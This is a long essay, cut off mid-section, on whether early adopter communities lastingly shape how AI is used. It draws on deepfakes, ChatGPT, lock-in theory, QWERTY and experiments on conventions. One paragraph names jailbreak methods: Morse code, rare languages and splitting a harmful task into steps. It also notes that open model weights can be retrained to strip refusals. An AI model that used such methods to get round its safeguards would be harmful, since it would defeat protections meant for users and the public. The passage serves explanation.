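# Do early adopter communities durably shape the norms and uses of new AI capabilities?

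## The question and the terms

A small group takes up a new technology first, finds out what it is good for and settles into ways of using it. Most people arrive later. Researchers who study innovation have long asked how much of what the first group does survives once everyone else arrives. The question has practical importance for AI because a company can often choose who gets a new system first, and governments have to guess from the first months of use what will happen in the following years.

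Two cases from AI seem to give opposite answers. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" began posting fake pornographic videos that used AI software to put celebrities' faces on performers' bodies, as VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* recounts. This was the first popular use of AI face-swapping in video, though KQED's *Deepfakes* reports that most people at the time knew face-swapping as a harmless social media feature. Sexual deepfakes are still a leading misuse of AI. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that in a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, 7 percent said they had experienced some form of this abuse since turning 18.

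ChatGPT, the chatbot that the company OpenAI released in November 2022, changed a good deal more. Roughly 80 percent of its weekly users in early 2023 had typically male names, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reported. By mid-2026 people with typically female names accounted for most of its use, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). (Names are only a rough guide to gender, but a swing this large is hard to put down to bad guesses.)

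These facts are hard to compare because the deepfake case concerns what people do with a technology, while the ChatGPT case concerns who uses it. A habit can outlive the group that started it, so new users could be continuing what earlier users did. And a use that lasts for nine years may do so for reasons unrelated to its early adopters.

### People, norms and uses

The sociologist Everett Rogers popularized the study of how new things spread with *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), which sorted people by when they adopt. The first 2.5 percent are innovators and the next 13.5 percent are early adopters, followed by the early majority, the late majority and the laggards. A looser sense of "early adopter" is more useful for AI. It merges Rogers's first two groups and means a person who takes up a technology well before most of its eventual users.

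The word "eventual" makes the definition hard to apply while a technology is still spreading, because nobody yet knows the final number of users. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that around 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. If nearly all adults end up using it, all of those people fall within Rogers's first 16 percent, including many who seemed late compared with the users of early 2023. A claim about ChatGPT's "early" users therefore needs a date, since "early" can mean the first weeks or the first three years.

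Early adopters form a community when they talk to one another, share methods and judge one another's conduct. Someone who privately asked a chatbot for recipes in its first week was an early adopter but not, on that basis, a member of a community. The 2017 deepfake forum was a community, and so were some smaller groups among ChatGPT's first users, but those users as a whole were not. The distinction matters because users who aren't in contact with one another can pass on very little except through the product itself, for instance when a developer adjusts it to suit the people already using it.

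A community may pass on a norm, a convention or a use. A use is anything people do with the technology, whether or not anyone expects it of them. On a forum where people post pictures they have made with AI, for example, making the pictures is a use. If nearly everyone there also posts the written instruction that produced each picture, that habit could be a norm or a convention, depending on what keeps it going.

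A community's practice is a convention if members follow it because they expect the others to follow it and everyone gains from doing it the same way. This is roughly the philosopher David Lewis's analysis in *Convention* (1969), which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as still arguably the received view. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people want to match one another and have more than one good way to do so. Greetings are the usual example. Some groups bow and others shake hands, and either works if both people do the same thing. A convention could therefore always have been different; in the phrase of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventions are "up to us". This gives first users a chance to set the convention, since nothing in human nature or the surrounding world settles the choice. The critical mass is the share of people who must adopt one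 option before the rest have reason to follow.

The posting habit is a norm if members also think that people ought to do it, and show approval or disapproval. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, whose account of norms underlies *Norms in the Wild*, distinguishes empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what others do, from normative expectations, which are beliefs about what others think one should do. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm as long as they hold both beliefs, and may stop if they lose either. A member who leaves out the instruction and merely gets fewer useful replies has broken a convention. If other members reprimand that person, the habit is also a norm. Many habits are both, and a record of what people posted often won't show whether a particular habit is a convention, a norm or both.

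A norm or use is "durable" if it still holds when most of the people following it arrived after the early period. This definition relies on turnover, the replacement or outnumbering of early members by newcomers. Turnover is a better test than calendar time in a field where products change every few months. If a forum's ten founders keep their habits for ten years but few newcomers adopt them, those habits are not durable in this sense.

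A use can shrink as a share of all use while growing in absolute numbers if total use grows faster. The share matters for judging whether the first users set the character of a technology, but the absolute number matters to the victims of a misuse.

### The systems

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer then trains it further, largely on people's ratings of its answers, partly to teach it to refuse certain requests. An image generator produces a picture from a written description, a photograph or both. The face-swapping software of 2017 did less and took more work to use. Its user had to feed it hundreds of images of one face and train it against a chosen video, as VICE describes, whereas current tools can make a convincing sexual image from ordinary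 photographs of a person. Early users therefore needed patience and some technical skill that later users don't, which is one reason to doubt that the two groups want the same things.

Both kinds of system store what they have learned in weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and who holds the weights affects how much control the company has. When the weights stay on a company's servers, people reach the model through an app, a website or a programming interface that lets other software send it requests. The company can keep records, close accounts and change the model's behavior for everyone at once. When a company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on a private machine and modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, stresses that such a release is irreversible because saved copies stay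 in circulation even if hosting sites take theirs down, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction. Modified versions can circulate in the same way. What the first users of an open-weights model build may therefore persist after they lose interest and even if the developer objects, whereas a trick that early users discover in a model on a company's server works only until the company manages to block it.

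A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Methods include writing the request in Morse code, translating it into a language that was rare in the training text, and splitting a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. Many leading models now resist most of these methods, though people keep finding others. A determined user of an open-weight model has less need for jailbreaks, because another round of training can remove the refusals.

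### Why early and late use might match

If the first users of a technology put it to a certain use, and that use is common years later, one explanation is a founder effect. This is a lasting influence of the first members on a group that would have turned out differently had others come first. The term comes from population genetics, where a few colonists can pass their particular genes on to a whole island's population. The strongest case for founder effects in technology is that first users create the conditions later users meet. They write the guides and add-on software, make the rules and enforce them as moderators, and give the community a reputation that determines who joins next. Members of the deepfake forums, for example, produced a program called FakeApp that spared later users most of the technical work. Newcomers then find one use easy and well supported and the alternatives hard,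 so they adopt that use even if they don't share the founders' tastes.

A common cause would produce the same match without any influence. Some factor, such as demand, product design or the law, persists from the beginning and pushes early and later users the same way. VICE notes that people have pasted female celebrities' faces onto photographs of pornographic performers for as long as photo editing has existed. People who wanted such pictures existed before the software and would have found it eventually, whoever posted first. On this view, the first users are an early and probably unusually eager sample of the people who would want the software. If other people had taken their place, with the same demand and the same software, later use would have looked much the same.

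There may also be no general match to explain. Any technology has dozens of early uses, and somebody looking back can easily pick out the one that is still around and call it the origin. Suppose that fraud is prominent among the first users of 20 out of 100 technologies, and is still prominent later in 5 of those 20. Suppose it also becomes prominent later in 20 of the other 80. The rate is one in four either way, so knowing about early fraud would not help a forecaster predict later fraud. Yet the 5 matching cases make good stories, and few people write about the 15 where early fraud died away. A reader who knows only the stories will conclude that early misuse predicts later misuse. The deepfake case deserves the same suspicion, since it is famous partly because the problem never went away.

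The practical implications depend on which explanation is right. If there is a founder effect, developers have a reason to try seeding, which means deliberately choosing or guiding the first users to influence later ones. If a common cause drives both early and later use, early use is still a good forecast, but seeding will achieve little, and anyone who wants a different outcome has to change the design or the law. If early and later use appear to match only because of how the cases were selected, early use is not a reliable forecast. More than one explanation can be true. Existing demand may have made sexual deepfakes likely, while the first forum made them arrive sooner and spread further. The question is then how much each contributed.

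### Telling the explanations apart

Four kinds of evidence can separate a founder effect from a common cause, at least in principle.

| Evidence | Expected under a founder effect | Expected under a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Assign first users at random to separate copies of one product | Copies with different kinds of founder still differ after the founders have gone | Copies drift toward the same pattern |
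| Remove the founding community | The use shrinks and stays small | The use returns among people with no tie to the founders |
| Compare similar products that had different first users | Later uses differ as the first users did | Later uses look alike |
| Follow cohorts, each made up of the users who joined in one period | Newcomers arrive with other habits and pick up the early members' habits through contact | Newcomers show the same habits with or without contact |

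Random assignment is the most convincing of these, because chance decides who founds each copy, so demand, design and law can differ between copies only by accident. But it requires many communities, since a thousand people divided between two copies still give a comparison of only two communities. Even copies with identical founders may diverge because of a small early event. That would be path dependence, where the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on present conditions, but it would not show that the kind of founder mattered. An experimenter therefore needs several copies for each kind of founder, to test whether the difference between kinds is larger than the variation within each. In practice, this pushes experiments toward small groups and simple tasks, which are very different from a product with millions of users.

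Website bans can provide natural experiments in removing a community. Reddit, for instance, banned its deepfake forum, as DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* reported. If the use collapses after a removal and nothing else changed at the time, the community was probably sustaining it. If the use continues, the founders may still be responsible, since their software and guides could have spread before the ban. Early removals are therefore more informative than late ones, but they are rare because sites seldom ban a community before it has attracted attention.

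Comparing products is difficult because first users are not randomly assigned. A company that publishes its model's weights attracts people who like to modify software, and it also gives up control over what they do. If misuse is later more common with that model than on a rival's servers, the first users and the form of release explain it equally well. The comparison is most informative when two products share a design and a legal setting but happened to attract different first users, for example because they began in different countries or circles of friends.

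Usage logs make it fairly easy to follow cohorts and are good for telling whether a change in overall use came from old users changing their habits or from new users arriving with different ones. They are less useful for identifying causes. What a person does with a chatbot in a given month might depend on when they joined, how long ago that was, and what the product and the world are like that month. Because the current date is always the joining date plus the time since, nobody can vary one of these three while holding the other two fixed. An analyst has to assume something about the effect of at least one of them, and the conclusion can depend on that assumption.

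None of these methods helps if researchers choose their cases from memory. They can avoid this fairly easily by selecting technologies by a rule that ignores their outcomes, recording the early uses of each from documents written at the time, and only then looking up which uses lasted and which faded.

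## Theory: when early habits last and when they fade

Early habits reach later users only if newcomers have some reason to do as the first users did. Theories differ mainly over what that reason is. In some, newcomers benefit from matching existing users. In others, it is enough that people copy, whether or not they benefit, or that founders leave behind rules that nobody gets around to changing.

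### Increasing returns

A technology has increasing returns if each new user makes it more worthwhile for the next. A telephone becomes more useful as more friends have one, and a machine improves as its makers learn from the people using it. The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in the 1980s that small early accidents can decide the competition between such technologies. Snarkmarket's *The murmur of the snarkmatrix…* quotes a passage in which he compares this mechanism to the founder effect in genetics.

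The usual illustration is the Pólya urn, named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this indefinitely. If 8 of the first 10 draws are red, the urn holds 9 red balls and 3 blue, so the chance of red on the next draw is 9/12, or 75 percent. The expected long-run share of red is also 75 percent, because when a fraction x of the balls is red, the next ball added is red with probability x, which leaves the expected share at x. The actual long-run share typically differs from this by about 12 percentage points. After 800 reds in the first 1,000 draws, the typical deviation would be just over one point, because each new ball barely changes the share in an urn that already holds more than 1,000.

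Nothing pulls the urn back toward an even split, and before the first draw every final share is equally likely. Scott Page (2006) points out in *Path Dependence* that the order of the draws doesn't affect the urn's contents. Eight reds followed by two blues leave the same urn as two blues followed by eight reds. So the urn isn't path dependent on a strict definition, even though its early draws have a lasting effect.

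*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) adds people's preferences, which the urn also leaves out. Two technologies, A and B, compete for two equally common kinds of buyer, who arrive in random order and never switch after buying. One kind prefers A and the other prefers B, but both value a technology more when more people have already bought it. Suppose buyers who prefer B start buying A once A leads by 10 buyers, while those who prefer A hold out until B leads by 20. The lead moves up and down at random until it reaches one of those limits, and from then on everyone buys the leader. A wins two times in three because the buyers who prefer it hold out longer. But even someone who knows exactly what buyers want can't predict which technology will win a particular market.

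Arthur called the final state lock-in. According to the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the winner isn't necessarily the better technology, and standard taxes or subsidies may not dislodge it. Lock-in depends on a technology continuing to gain value as more people use it. If popularity adds no value, buyers choose what they like and each technology's share approaches half, regardless of which buyers came first. If extra users stop adding value early enough, both technologies can survive.

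Even strong increasing returns don't guarantee that early events matter, because one technology's returns may be much larger than the other's. In Page's example, electric cars outsold gasoline cars at first, but people could carry gasoline in a can to farms that had no electricity, and most Americans lived in the countryside. If history ran a million times, Page argues, gasoline would probably win nearly all of them. In Arthur's account, gasoline gained a small lead over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs were temporarily better, and large manufacturers then magnified that lead. Both accounts are plausible. Page and Arthur disagree about how large an early lead gasoline's rivals could have had and still lost, and we can't settle that from a single run of history.

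### The keyboard dispute

The best-known alleged case of lock-in is QWERTY, the standard English-language keyboard layout. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, developed it around 1872 while trying to stop the metal arms of his typewriter from jamming. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Other makers sold other layouts, including one that placed ten very common letters in the middle row.

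Touch typing arrived late in that decade, and its methods were based from the start on the layout used by Remington, which made Sholes's machine. In David's account this gave QWERTY its decisive advantage. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices had. Makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so the makers adapted to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main producers of rival designs began offering QWERTY too. David concluded that the industry had settled too early on "the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy tests in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's layout seemed to pay for itself within ten days of full-time work.

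*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. The two economists' shorter version, *Typing Errors* (*Reason*, 1996), examines the Navy tests in detail. The testers compared the Dvorak group's first and last scores, but for the QWERTY group they averaged the first four scores and the last four, which shrank that group's measured improvement. One later investigator reported that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself. In a test the US government commissioned in the 1950s, ten typists who switched to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice, four hours a day, to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Ten people per group is a small sample, but this test is better evidence than the Navy's.

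*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also casts doubt on the "accident." Galbraith and Kay counted how often two neighboring arms of an early Remington would strike one after the other if someone typed out a book by Mark Twain. This would happen 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. Sholes's layout was therefore very good at keeping neighboring arms from striking in succession, which was what he needed in the 1870s.

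These criticisms undermine the claim that the market chose badly more than the claim that an early choice lasted. Keyboards no longer have metal arms, and if QWERTY is about as good as its rivals, merit can't explain why nearly everyone uses it, which fits a convention. Liebowitz and Margolis would answer that rival machines competed in public typing contests, that their makers had every incentive to offer something faster, and that QWERTY won anyway. If so, it might have won even if the early choices had been different. In David's account, the layout lasted mainly because of manufacturers, teachers and trained typists, who had tied their machines or skills to it, and ordinary early buyers played little part.

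Laboratory experiments are also inconclusive. Hossain and Morgan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), had people choose between competing platforms in sixty runs. No group got stuck on the worse platform, even when it had a large head start. Heggedal and Helland (2012) reproduced that result, but it no longer held after they made apparently harmless changes to the payoffs. People can escape a bad standard, but whether they do seems to depend on details that an outsider might not notice.

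### How growth wears a habit away

Many early habits have much weaker support than a keyboard layout does. People may copy them only because others do, and many newcomers won't copy them at all. The simple model below illustrates how fast such a habit fades, using numbers that don't come from any real community.

A community has n users, of whom a share x follow some practice. A newcomer copies a randomly chosen user with probability c. Otherwise the newcomer follows personal taste, which favors the practice with probability r. The chance that the newcomer adopts the practice is therefore

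p = cx + (1 − c)r

Each arrival moves the share by (p − x)/n on average, to a close approximation, so

dx/dn = −(1 − c)(x − r)/n

If the community began with n₀ users and a share x₀, the solution is

x − r = (x₀ − r) × (n/n₀)^(−(1 − c))

The gap between current practice and newcomers' taste shrinks as the community grows, and it shrinks faster when people copy less. Suppose 80 percent of the founders follow the practice but only 20 percent of newcomers would choose it for themselves. The model gives these average shares:

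| Chance that a newcomer copies (c) | After tenfold growth | After thousandfold growth | After millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 22% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 50% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 76% | 72% |
| 1 (the Pólya urn) | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If nine in ten newcomers copy existing members (c = 0.9), the gap between how common a habit is and how common newcomers' own tastes would make it halves by the time the community has grown a thousandfold. If only half of newcomers copy, the gap halves after fourfold growth. For any value of c below 1, the founders' influence eventually disappears, although this may take longer than the product lasts. The number of people with the habit can still rise as their share falls. If the community starts with 100 people and c is 0.5, 80 people follow the practice at first, and about 22,000 out of 100,000 do after thousandfold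 growth.

If newcomers' own taste matched the founders', the share would stay at 80 percent whatever the value of c. So a researcher who wants to estimate c needs a community whose founders had different tastes from the people who came later.

One important assumption is that nobody leaves. If the community stayed the same size, with newcomers replacing members who left at random, the gap would halve after about seven complete replacements of the membership when c is 0.9. But departures alone don't erase early habits. Page describes an urn that loses its oldest ball whenever a new one goes in, and it ends up all one color. A community moves away from where it began only if newcomers have tastes of their own.

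The model has no formal rules that could stop newcomers from following their own taste. Its population is also well mixed, so a newcomer is equally likely to copy any member, veteran or not. On a real forum, a few founders may write most of the posts that newcomers read, which would slow the decline. A wave of newcomers who mostly read one another's posts would speed it up.

### Tipping points

Growth has a very different effect if newcomers who copy do whatever most users do. With c still at 0.9 and r at 20 percent, 92 percent of newcomers adopt a practice that has a majority (the 90 percent who copy and a fifth of the rest). Only 2 percent adopt it when it lacks one. As a community grows, its adoption rate therefore climbs toward 92 percent if it starts at 80 percent, and sinks toward 2 percent if it starts at 40 percent. Both outcomes are stable, and the tipping point between them is 50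 percent. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a broad class of urns in which the chance of adding a color doesn't simply match its share. Such systems typically have several possible end states, and random early fluctuations determine which one they reach.

Lock-in is now possible even though most newcomers would choose otherwise on their own, but only if many of them conform. With r at 20 percent, the high outcome exists only if more than three in eight newcomers follow the majority. Below that share, even unanimous founders can't keep the practice going.

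People differ in how many others must act before they will. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this with an imaginary crowd of 100 people in a square. One will riot alone, one will join if a single person is rioting, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first rioter brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person who needed one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the riot stops at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical. An observer who saw only the results might conclude that one crowd was violent and the other peaceful. For early adopters, this means that a small difference in who arrives first could greatly change how a community behaves, and that its later conduct may be a poor guide to what its members want.

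The tipping point depends on what people gain from each choice. *Mathematical Modelling of Ethical AI Use in Higher Education* (Ogbo, Song and colleagues, 2026) models students who use AI either responsibly or opportunistically and who lose k in payoff when they differ from a peer. If opportunistic use is otherwise worth d more, responsible use becomes the better choice only when the share of students using AI responsibly exceeds 1/2 + d/2k. If d is 40 percent of k, the tipping point is 70 percent. If d is larger than k, responsible early students can't hold the norm in place, however many there are. If k is zero, their choices give later students no reason to follow them. The paper then adds a reward for students who reflect seriously on how AI helped them. In the simulations, responsible use took over abruptly once the reward passed about 1.5, on a scale where the effort of reflecting counts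 as a loss of 1. That figure has no practical meaning because no real students took part, but the model shows why changing an assignment could work where a policy statement fails.

Latecomers can also overturn early conventions once they reach a tipping point. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated people on a network who follow the majority of their neighbors, along with a committed minority who never change their minds. If the minority stayed put, it needed roughly 25 percent of the population to win, which is within the range that laboratory experiments suggest. If its members moved around even slightly, a tenth of that could be enough. Longer memories slowed the change, but given enough time the minority nearly always won. These results depend partly on the model's assumptions that ordinary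 members have no preferences of their own and that the minority never gives up or leaves. Still, they suggest that early conventions are safest in settled groups with long memories, and most at risk from a few determined people who move between groups.

### Founding conditions and rival meanings

In the models so far, each person takes up or drops a practice. Organizations can also preserve practices by building them into job descriptions, training and budgets. In a 1965 essay, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe observed that organizations founded in the same period tend to resemble one another and to keep that resemblance for generations, a pattern later researchers called imprinting. Trades older than the factory, such as construction, still relied heavily on self-employed and family labor in the mid-twentieth century, while industries that arose later had more clerks and managers. Stinchcombe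 suggested that an old form may survive because it still works well, because tradition and the people who benefit protect it, or because it faces little competition.

Imprinting is different from a founder effect, though the two are easy to confuse. Stinchcombe's organizations resembled one another because the same technology, law and labor were available when they began. If early users of a new AI tool write rules to deal with its first defects, and those rules outlast the defects, that would be imprinting, but it wouldn't show that those users' personalities or values mattered.

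Historians of technology have also questioned whether early and late users are dealing with the same object. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker argued in 1984 that a new technology means different things to different groups, and that its design settles only when the important groups stop disagreeing about what problem it solves. They called this closure, and their approach is known as the social construction of technology. Their main example was the bicycle. The athletic young men who first rode the high-wheeled model of the 1870s saw it as a daring sporting machine, while many women and older men considered it dangerous, and for women also improper. By the end of the century the low "safety" bicycle had replaced it, so the design the first riders favored did not become the standard.

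However, a community's standards can outlast the practices they were meant to defend, and the early riders kept some influence in this way. Air-filled tires were introduced to cure vibration, which sporting cyclists didn't regard as a problem, and many laughed at the tires. When riders using them started winning races, the cyclists who cared about speed accepted them and the disagreement ended. The early riders' machine disappeared, but they had judged machines by racing them, and racing helped determine what replaced it.

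### The telephone

The telephone is a counterexample because industry leaders tried for decades to dictate how people used it and failed. The sociologist Claude Fischer describes this history in *America Calling* (1992). Many of the industry's early managers came from the telegraph business and saw the telephone, too, as a tool for short, practical messages. They sold it to businesses and to well-off households, which could use it to order groceries or call a doctor. Companies often treated chatting as a misuse that tied up the lines, and some tried to discourage it. In 1909 a manager in Seattle had a sample of household calls monitored and classed about 30 percent as idle gossip. Subscribers kept chatting, especially women and people in rural areas, for whom a call could relieve isolation. The industry didn't begin to advertise friendly conversation as a reason to own a telephone until the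 1920s.

Imprinting explains the behavior of the telephone companies fairly well but that of their customers badly. Managers held on to telegraph habits long after customers had found another use for the telephone. Customers already wanted to talk to friends and relatives, and a company could hardly separate gossip from grocery orders without listening in. Each friend who got a telephone also made social calls more attractive, so increasing returns helped a use that the companies opposed.

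The telephone is less clear-cut as evidence about early adopters. Some early household subscribers surely chatted from the beginning, so later users may have picked up the habit from them as well as from ordinary sociability. The case does show that promoting one use to the first customers and disapproving of another may achieve little when later users want the disapproved use and the technology allows it.

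### Rules, manners and private uses

Early rules should outlast other early habits if someone writes them down or builds them into code. A newcomer can ignore a custom but can't post a 300-character message where the software allows only 280. Increasing returns predict that such a rule becomes harder to change as people build tools and skills around it, and imprinting predicts that it may remain after the problem it was meant to solve is gone. Wikipedia is an obvious place to look for both effects, because its editors wrote many of its central policies in the first few years. But Pinch and Bijker's approach suggests that new groups may change what a rule means in practice even if its wording stays the same. The copying model doesn't cover rules that newcomers can't refuse, though whoever controls the code can still change them.

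Theories differ on how informal manners change as a community grows. Simple copying predicts a gradual decline, with the speed depending on how many newcomers copy. Threshold models predict that manners will hold or even strengthen while most people visibly follow them, then decline quickly, so the shape of a decline can help show which theory fits. The pace of arrival also matters, because newcomers will mostly see veterans if they join one at a time but mostly see each other if a thousand join together. Under imprinting, manners are more likely to last where an organization teaches them to each new member. Increasing returns help preserve manners only if they are worth more to each person when others share them, which may be true of using clear subject lines but probably isn't true of politeness to beginners.

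A use that needs no one else's cooperation, such as making a picture at home for oneself, should depend least on who came first. Matching other people brings no benefit, so no tipping point protects the early use, and the copying model predicts a fairly quick drift toward whatever later users want. Increasing returns can still operate through tools if the first users write software or guides that make one use easier for people who have never heard of them, as the makers of FakeApp did for face-swapping. In Pinch and Bijker's approach, different groups can also go on using the same product for different purposes without having to agree. When a private use remains common after its founders have gone, the most likely reason is that many people wanted it anyway, unless they still depend on something the founders made.

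## Experiments on conventions, turnover and who goes first

On a real forum, researchers can't easily tell whether newcomers copy the first members or want the same things. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by introducing a habit that newcomers wouldn't have chosen, or by deciding at random who goes first.

### Replacing people one at a time

The psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell published the classic experiment on turnover in 1961. It used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a completely dark room seems to drift by a few centimeters. They filled small groups mostly with their own assistants, who announced much larger distances, and the real participants gave inflated estimates too. They then replaced one person at a time with a newcomer, starting with the assistants, and had the group estimate again after each change.

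The exaggeration lasted for about four or five rounds of replacement after the last assistant had gone, according to Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. Estimates then returned to the level of groups that had never included an assistant. In a group of four, by roughly that point no remaining member has ever sat with an assistant, so the exaggeration did reach people who learned it second-hand, but it didn't last long among them.

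Jacobs and Campbell concluded that social influence alone can't sustain an arbitrary tradition against "continuous spontaneous innovation in a natural direction" (quoted in Caldwell and Eve, 2014, *Persistence of Contrasting Traditions in Cultural Evolution*). This innovation corresponds to the pull of newcomers' own taste in the copying model. Newcomers could see the light for themselves, and their own perception gradually outweighed what they heard from others.

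Planted habits lasted better when the sociologist Lynne Zucker repeated the experiment in 1977. Her instructions described the group as part of an organization, and newcomers reproduced the exaggerated estimates more faithfully. Mesoudi and Whiten suggest that people conform more readily in a group they feel they belong to. The result also fits imprinting, since people may feel more bound by a habit when it seems to be how an organization does things.

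Advice can sustain a convention better than example does. In a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher, which Mesoudi and Whiten also describe, successive pairs played a game in which both players gained by making the same choice but preferred different ones. Long-lasting conventions formed, with occasional abrupt changes, when players left advice for their successors, but choices kept fluctuating when successors saw only a record of earlier choices. If this carries over to online communities, early members' guides may preserve their habits better than their old posts do.

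Caldwell and Eve tested whether early habits last longer when people can't easily judge the alternatives. They arranged 100 people in 20 chains of five and paid them to build the tallest tower they could from dry spaghetti and modeling clay. The first builder in each chain saw photographs of two towers built by the experimenter, either both on a square plan or both on a tripod plan. Each later builder saw photographs of the two towers that came just before their own. The researchers told builders in half of the chains that each tower would be put through structural tests before it was measured. No tests took place, but the warning made builders less sure which designs would earn more.

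In the chains that expected tests, the original plan was still recognizable in the towers of the third, fourth and fifth builders, who had never seen the experimenter's own. In the other chains, those builders' towers resembled the original plan no more than the alternative. The square plan was the worse one. Even so, late builders in the worried chains that began with it kept many of its features, and their towers averaged 37 centimeters, against 49 in the worried chains that began with tripods. (Caldwell and Eve left out two chains in which the story about tests seemed unconvincing, but including them didn't change which results were significant.)

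Chatbot users often can't tell whether a phrase they copied from a guide improved the answer, so prompting habits are good candidates for this kind of persistence. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* (2026) adds that people may keep an ineffective method just because it looks right.

Separate groups can also end up alike when one option clearly pays more. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties including traditions of rule giving*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues (2004) had groups of four students choose between red and blue word puzzles, and replaced the longest-serving member every 12 minutes. A red puzzle paid each student 10 cents, while a blue one paid 25 cents but forced the group to wait before the next puzzle. Solving either took about a minute, so with a three-minute wait, red earned about 10 cents a minute and blue about 6. All six groups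 in that condition strongly preferred red by the fourth generation. With a one-minute wait, blue was slightly better, at about 12.5 cents a minute. Most groups in that condition kept switching between the two, and the overall preference for blue was weak.

The payoffs explain why the six groups that chose red agreed with one another, although members did pass on advice. An observer who saw only those groups might think that each had inherited a tradition from its founders. Baum and colleagues could identify the payoffs as a common cause because they could change the waiting time while holding everything else constant.

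### Overturning a convention from inside

A convention can also collapse while all its founders are still present. For *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the rest of the group was doing or how large it was, yet every group soon agreed on a single name. The researchers then added accomplices who always typed a different one.

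In five groups, accomplices made up at most 21 percent of the population, and on average only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, accomplices made up between 25 and 31 percent, and most of the other members adopted the new name in every group. One group that didn't switch differed from its successful counterpart by a single accomplice.

Ten groups are enough to show that a tipping point exists, as the threshold models predict, but not to locate it in other settings. Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent isn't a universal figure. In their model, the threshold depends on how many past rounds people take into account, though it stays well below half even when people have very long memories. Their participants also had no reason to care which name won. In simulations of people with some bias toward the old convention, the minority needed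 to be only slightly larger, but a community that thinks its convention is morally right might resist much more strongly.

Newcomers may be able to overturn even a unanimous early convention without outnumbering the founders, if enough of them insist on doing something else. A group of stubborn veterans could have the same power over newcomers, although the experiment didn't test that. The speed of change may also depend on the rest of the group. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* reports simulations of 1,000 people. Change was rapid when more than 25 percent were committed to the alternative, and didn't happen within the simulated period when fewer than 19 percent were. Between those figures, the delay depended heavily on how many people were inclined to follow trends.

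Conventions can also outlast the preferences that produced them. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, participants' preferences gradually shifted until a norm that had suited the group harmed it. Many groups kept the norm anyway, because nobody wanted to take the loss that came with being among the first to leave. This is closer to the case of early adopters who want different things from later users, except that in the experiment the same people changed their minds.

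### False starts in a music market

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts and the mathematician Peter Dodds came close to running the history of one product several times. In their Music Lab experiments, published in 2006, more than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download those they liked. Some saw only the names of songs and bands. The others entered one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* recounts. The researchers assigned visitors to worlds at random, and every world began with no downloads.

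*Transient dynamics in trial-offer markets with social influence* reports that the worlds developed in dramatically different ways. One song of middling appeal finished first in one world and fortieth in another. The best songs, as judged by visitors who couldn't see the counts, rarely did very badly, and the worst rarely did very well, but results for the rest could vary widely. The worlds diverged more when the site listed songs in order of popularity than when it scattered them around the page.

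This is strong evidence of path dependence, because the songs, the website and the kind of visitor were the same in every world. It doesn't show whether the character of the first users matters, because the first visitors to each world were random samples of the same public. Each visitor came only once, so turnover was complete, and early visitors influenced later ones only through the counts they left behind.

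Salganik and Watts then tested whether a false early signal would last. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with about 12,000 participants, they let download counts build up and then reversed them in some worlds, so that the most popular song appeared with the count of the least popular, and so on down the ranking. For most songs the false popularity became at least partly real, as participants downloaded songs that looked like hits and neglected former favorites. But the very best songs recovered over time, and participants in the reversed worlds downloaded fewer songs overall.

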